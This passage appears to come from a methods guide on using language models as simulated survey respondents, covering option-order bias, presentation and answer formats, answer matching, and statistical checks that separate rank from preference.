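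All the models had a substantial A-bias. After averaging, the base models' answers were close to uniform, with every option about equally likely. The answers of models trained to follow instructions varied more from question to question but were still closer to uniform than to the census. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its answers were nearer to the census than to uniform on only 6 of the 25 questions.

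Averaging removes the effect of order, but it can't create a preference that the model doesn't have. An average of 50% may come from a model that is evenly divided in both orders or from one that always picks A. The researcher should look at the results for each order before averaging them. These questions also asked about things such as sex, income and health insurance, which a model without an assigned role doesn't have.

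The number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of options. Eight flu symptoms can be listed in 40,320 orders, which is too many to test with an expensive model. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used at most 5,000 orders for questions with more than six options, and at most 50 per question for OpenAI's models.

Rotation needs fewer orders. The first option moves to the end, then the next one, until every option has been in every position once, so eight symptoms need only eight orders. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) describes how Zhang and colleagues combined rotation with a correction for favoured labels on two tasks with 20 options each. The flip rate, which measures how often answers change with the order, fell from 0.33 to 0.14 and 0.18. Random shuffles can also remove an effect of reading "fever" just before "chills", but rotation can't, because it keeps most neighbours together.

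Studies disagree about which position models favour. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses*, asked nine models 62 questions from the World Values Survey and repeated each version of a question 25 times. All nine chose an option more often when it came last than when it came first. The preferred position or label may depend on the model and the prompt, so a researcher can't just apply a standard correction.

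Telling the model that the order is random doesn't solve the problem either. According to *GYROval* (2026), models still favour some options after this warning, and also when they reason step by step. It concludes that varying the order is the only workable remedy for hosted models that return only text.

Shuffling a scale from "very important" to "not important" would make no sense, but the researcher can reverse it. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the scale for half the samples and found an average difference between the two orders of about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or almost one step on a five-point scale.

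For select-all-that-apply questions, the researcher should record each option's position in the prompt, whether the model selected it and its rank in the output, because position can affect both selection and rank. In *Characterizing Positional Bias in Large Language Models*, Schilcher, Karasin and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models to describe six topics, such as Albert Einstein and climate change, presenting the topics in all 720 possible orders. Most models wrote about the topics in the order of the prompt, and when they left one out, it was usually the last one listed. The researcher should therefore also shuffle candidates that are rated separately if they all appear in one prompt.

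### What large comparisons of formats found

When a questionnaire has many questions, the researcher also has to decide whether the model should see its earlier answers. Kreutner and colleagues evaluated QSTN, their software for presenting questionnaires in several ways, on more than 40 million simulated survey responses. In one experiment, ten models took the roles of 7,530 participants in an American survey and rated their feelings towards 16 social groups from 0 to 100. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B. The last column shows how far its ratings would have to move, on average, to match the distribution of ratings from real people with the same race, gender and ideology.

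| Presentation | Requests per person | Tokens per person | Total running time | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions in one request | 1 | 865 | 1 h 35 min | 13.6 points |
| Each question in a fresh conversation | 16 | 4,576 | 3 h 22 min | 14.7 points |
| Questions in turn in one conversation | 16 | 8,504 | 9 h 29 min | 14.2 points |

Putting all the questions in one request was cheapest and, for this model, produced distributions closest to people's. It hardly improved predictions of individuals' ratings, which were off by 17.7 points on average, compared with 17.9 in fresh conversations. Results varied among smaller models. Gemma 3 4B, for example, came closest to people's distributions in fresh conversations. Kreutner and colleagues recommend the single request as a default for studies with long descriptions of each person, but only after testing it on the study's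 model and task.

That advice suits a study that predicts people. Fresh conversations are safer for a study of the model's own favourite answer, because earlier answers can change later ones, sometimes making them look more human. When the earlier questions and answers stayed in the conversation, Llama's ratings of gays and lesbians moved towards the middle of the scale, where more of the human answers were. Armstrong also recommends testing for such order effects before relying on simulated respondents.

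How the model gives its answer also matters. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods on four surveys of political attitudes in the United States and Germany, using ten open models and 32 million simulated responses. They generated the responses with QSTN, and these responses make up most of the 40 million in the QSTN study, so the two studies' findings on answer formats are not independent evidence.

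Making the model choose exactly one allowed option generally predicted individuals best. For groups, having the model write a probability for every option worked best overall. Reading the probability of the first token did poorly, and letting the model reason before answering didn't consistently help.

First-token probabilities were also unstable. Ahnert and colleagues showed the options as full text or with labels such as letters, in the original or reverse order, and measured how well a model's four answers agreed. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, models with 32 to 70 billion parameters scored 0.27 with first-token probabilities and 0.74 when they had to choose one option. A researcher who needs single-answer probabilities should therefore estimate them by counting replies where possible, rather than use first-token probabilities.

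These surveys show that changing the format can alter the measured agreement between a model and people, even with the same model and questions. All of them had one answer per question, so the results can't show which format is best for lists.

### Grouping and counting the answers

Researchers should merge different wordings of the same answer before counting them. In ProtoQA, Boratko and colleagues had two experts each group the human answers independently and then agree on a final version. They also tested automatic ways of matching new answers to these groups. Requiring identical wording found only 47% of the true matches. Allowing synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database, found 58% with almost no false matches. A language model that compared meanings found 66%, but about a quarter of its matches were wrong.

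The method used to match answers can change a result more than the model's ordering does. The first answer from a trained GPT-2 scored 29% when matches required identical wording, 36% when WordNet was used to match answers, and 55% when a language model was used. Human scores only moved from 78% to 81%. The person or program that matches the answers shouldn't see their ranks, because a coder who expects first answers to be better may accept a doubtful match at rank 1 and reject it at rank 3.

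Each group should count only once per list. If a model writes "take a shower" and then "have a wash", the second answer repeats the first. The researcher can leave the repeat in place as a failed match or delete it and move the later answers up, but should choose one rule beforehand and use it for every list.

Each question also needs enough human answers. Cheng and colleagues calculated that 100 are sufficient for a question with up to eight groups of answers, because there is then less than a 5% chance that the observed distribution will differ from the true one by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.2 or more. They also add one imaginary answer to every group before calculating the divergence, because the divergence would otherwise be infinite whenever a model never gave an answer that some people gave.

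Fixing the number of answers makes lists easier to compare. Xu and colleagues found that nearly all the models they tested selected too few options. Three of the models got an average of 33% of questions completely right, which rose to 54% when the prompt stated how many options were correct. It fell to 27% when the prompt instead gave the average number of correct options per question across the whole test.

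A survey question has no correct number of answers, but the researcher can ask both the model and people for exactly three. The drawback is that some third answers will be ones the respondent would not have offered freely. If the number of options a model selects also matters, the researcher should leave that number open and report it separately.

### First answers or all answers

Suppose a researcher asks 100 people for one thing to take to the beach, and 40 say a towel, 30 sunscreen, 10 a book and 20 something else. In 100 fresh conversations, a model answers "towel" 50 times, "sunscreen" 30 times and "book" 20 times. The researcher then collects 100 lists of three from the model. Every list contains these same three answers, with the towel first in 60 lists, sunscreen in 25 and the book in 15.

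The average human share of the first answers is 0.60 × 40% + 0.25 × 30% + 0.15 × 10% = 33%. The average over all three answers is (40% + 30% + 10%) / 3 = 27%, and together they cover 80% of people. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. Reporting only the 33% as a description of the model's lists makes the model's answers look more popular than they are. If the model had always put the towel first, the first-answer score would have been 40%, and the other two figures would have stayed the same.

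The researcher should choose first-answer or all-answer scoring based on whether the study is about what the model puts first or about its whole list. This choice and the choice of matching rule should be made before seeing any results. Otherwise, with two scoring methods and three matching rules, the researcher could pick the highest of six results, which may be high partly by chance.

The example also shows why 100 repetitions may not be enough. The standard error of a share p from n independent replies is

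√(p(1 − p) / n)

The towel was the answer in 50 of the 100 single-answer repetitions, which gives a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. The true share could easily be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The towel came first in 60% of the lists, but the standard error of the 10-point difference is about 7 points, so this is weak evidence that asking for a list changed the first answer. Halving the error would take 400 repetitions of each format.

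The sampling baseline supports the same conclusion. If the model drew its first answer from its single-answer distribution, the expected match at rank 1 would be 0.50 × 40% + 0.30 × 30% + 0.20 × 10% = 31%. The observed 33% is only 2 points higher, and the standard error of that difference is about 1.5 points.

### Separating rank from preference

With many questions, a regression can test whether rank adds anything to the model's preference. Each row of data is one listed answer, and the outcome is whether it matches people by a fixed rule, such as at least 10% of them giving it:

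logit P(match) = question effect + β × rank + γ × log(single-answer probability)

The logit is the log-odds of a match. The question effect accounts for some questions being easier to match than others. The researcher fits the regression first without the γ term and then with it. If β is clearly negative in the first fit and about zero in the second, later answers matched people less well only because the model preferred them less.

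In another invented example, a model gives two answers to each of 100 equally difficult questions. For each question, one answer has a single-answer probability of 60% and the other has 10%. The more likely answer comes first in 80 of the 100 lists.

| Single-answer probability | Matches at rank 1 | Matches at rank 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 of 80 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| 10% | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
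| Both | 44 of 100 (44%) | 26 of 100 (26%) |

Within each row, the match is the same at both ranks, so with the last term (the single-answer probability) included, β is 0 and γ is 0.77. Without that term, β is −0.80, and first answers seem much better than second ones.

The estimate of zero is imprecise because only 20 of the likelier answers came second and only 20 of the less likely ones came first. The standard error of β is about 0.39, so the data are compatible with a β of −0.7, nearly as large as the original effect. If the model always put its likelier answer first, the regression could barely separate the effect of rank from that of preference. Lists in reverse or random order help because they put likely answers in late positions. Adding questions also helps, since repeating one question mostly produces the same answers.

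If β stays clearly negative, the first position has an advantage that single answers don't explain. The model may tend to start lists with well-known items, or its first answer may make less common ones more likely to follow. An inaccurate estimate of the single-answer probability can also make β negative. If a model gives one answer 98 times out of 100 and two others once each, a researcher can't tell from the counts which of those two it prefers. The regression then underestimates γ and attributes some of the model's preference to rank. An answer that never appears in the single replies has an estimated probability of zero and therefore no logarithm, so the researcher has to add a small amount, such as half a reply, to every count.

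The relationship between the logarithm of the model's probability and the human match may also be nonlinear, which can produce a small nonzero β even when rank adds no information. The researcher can simulate lists from the single-answer distribution using the Plackett–Luce model and run the same regression on them. The researcher should then compare the real β with the simulated one rather than with zero.
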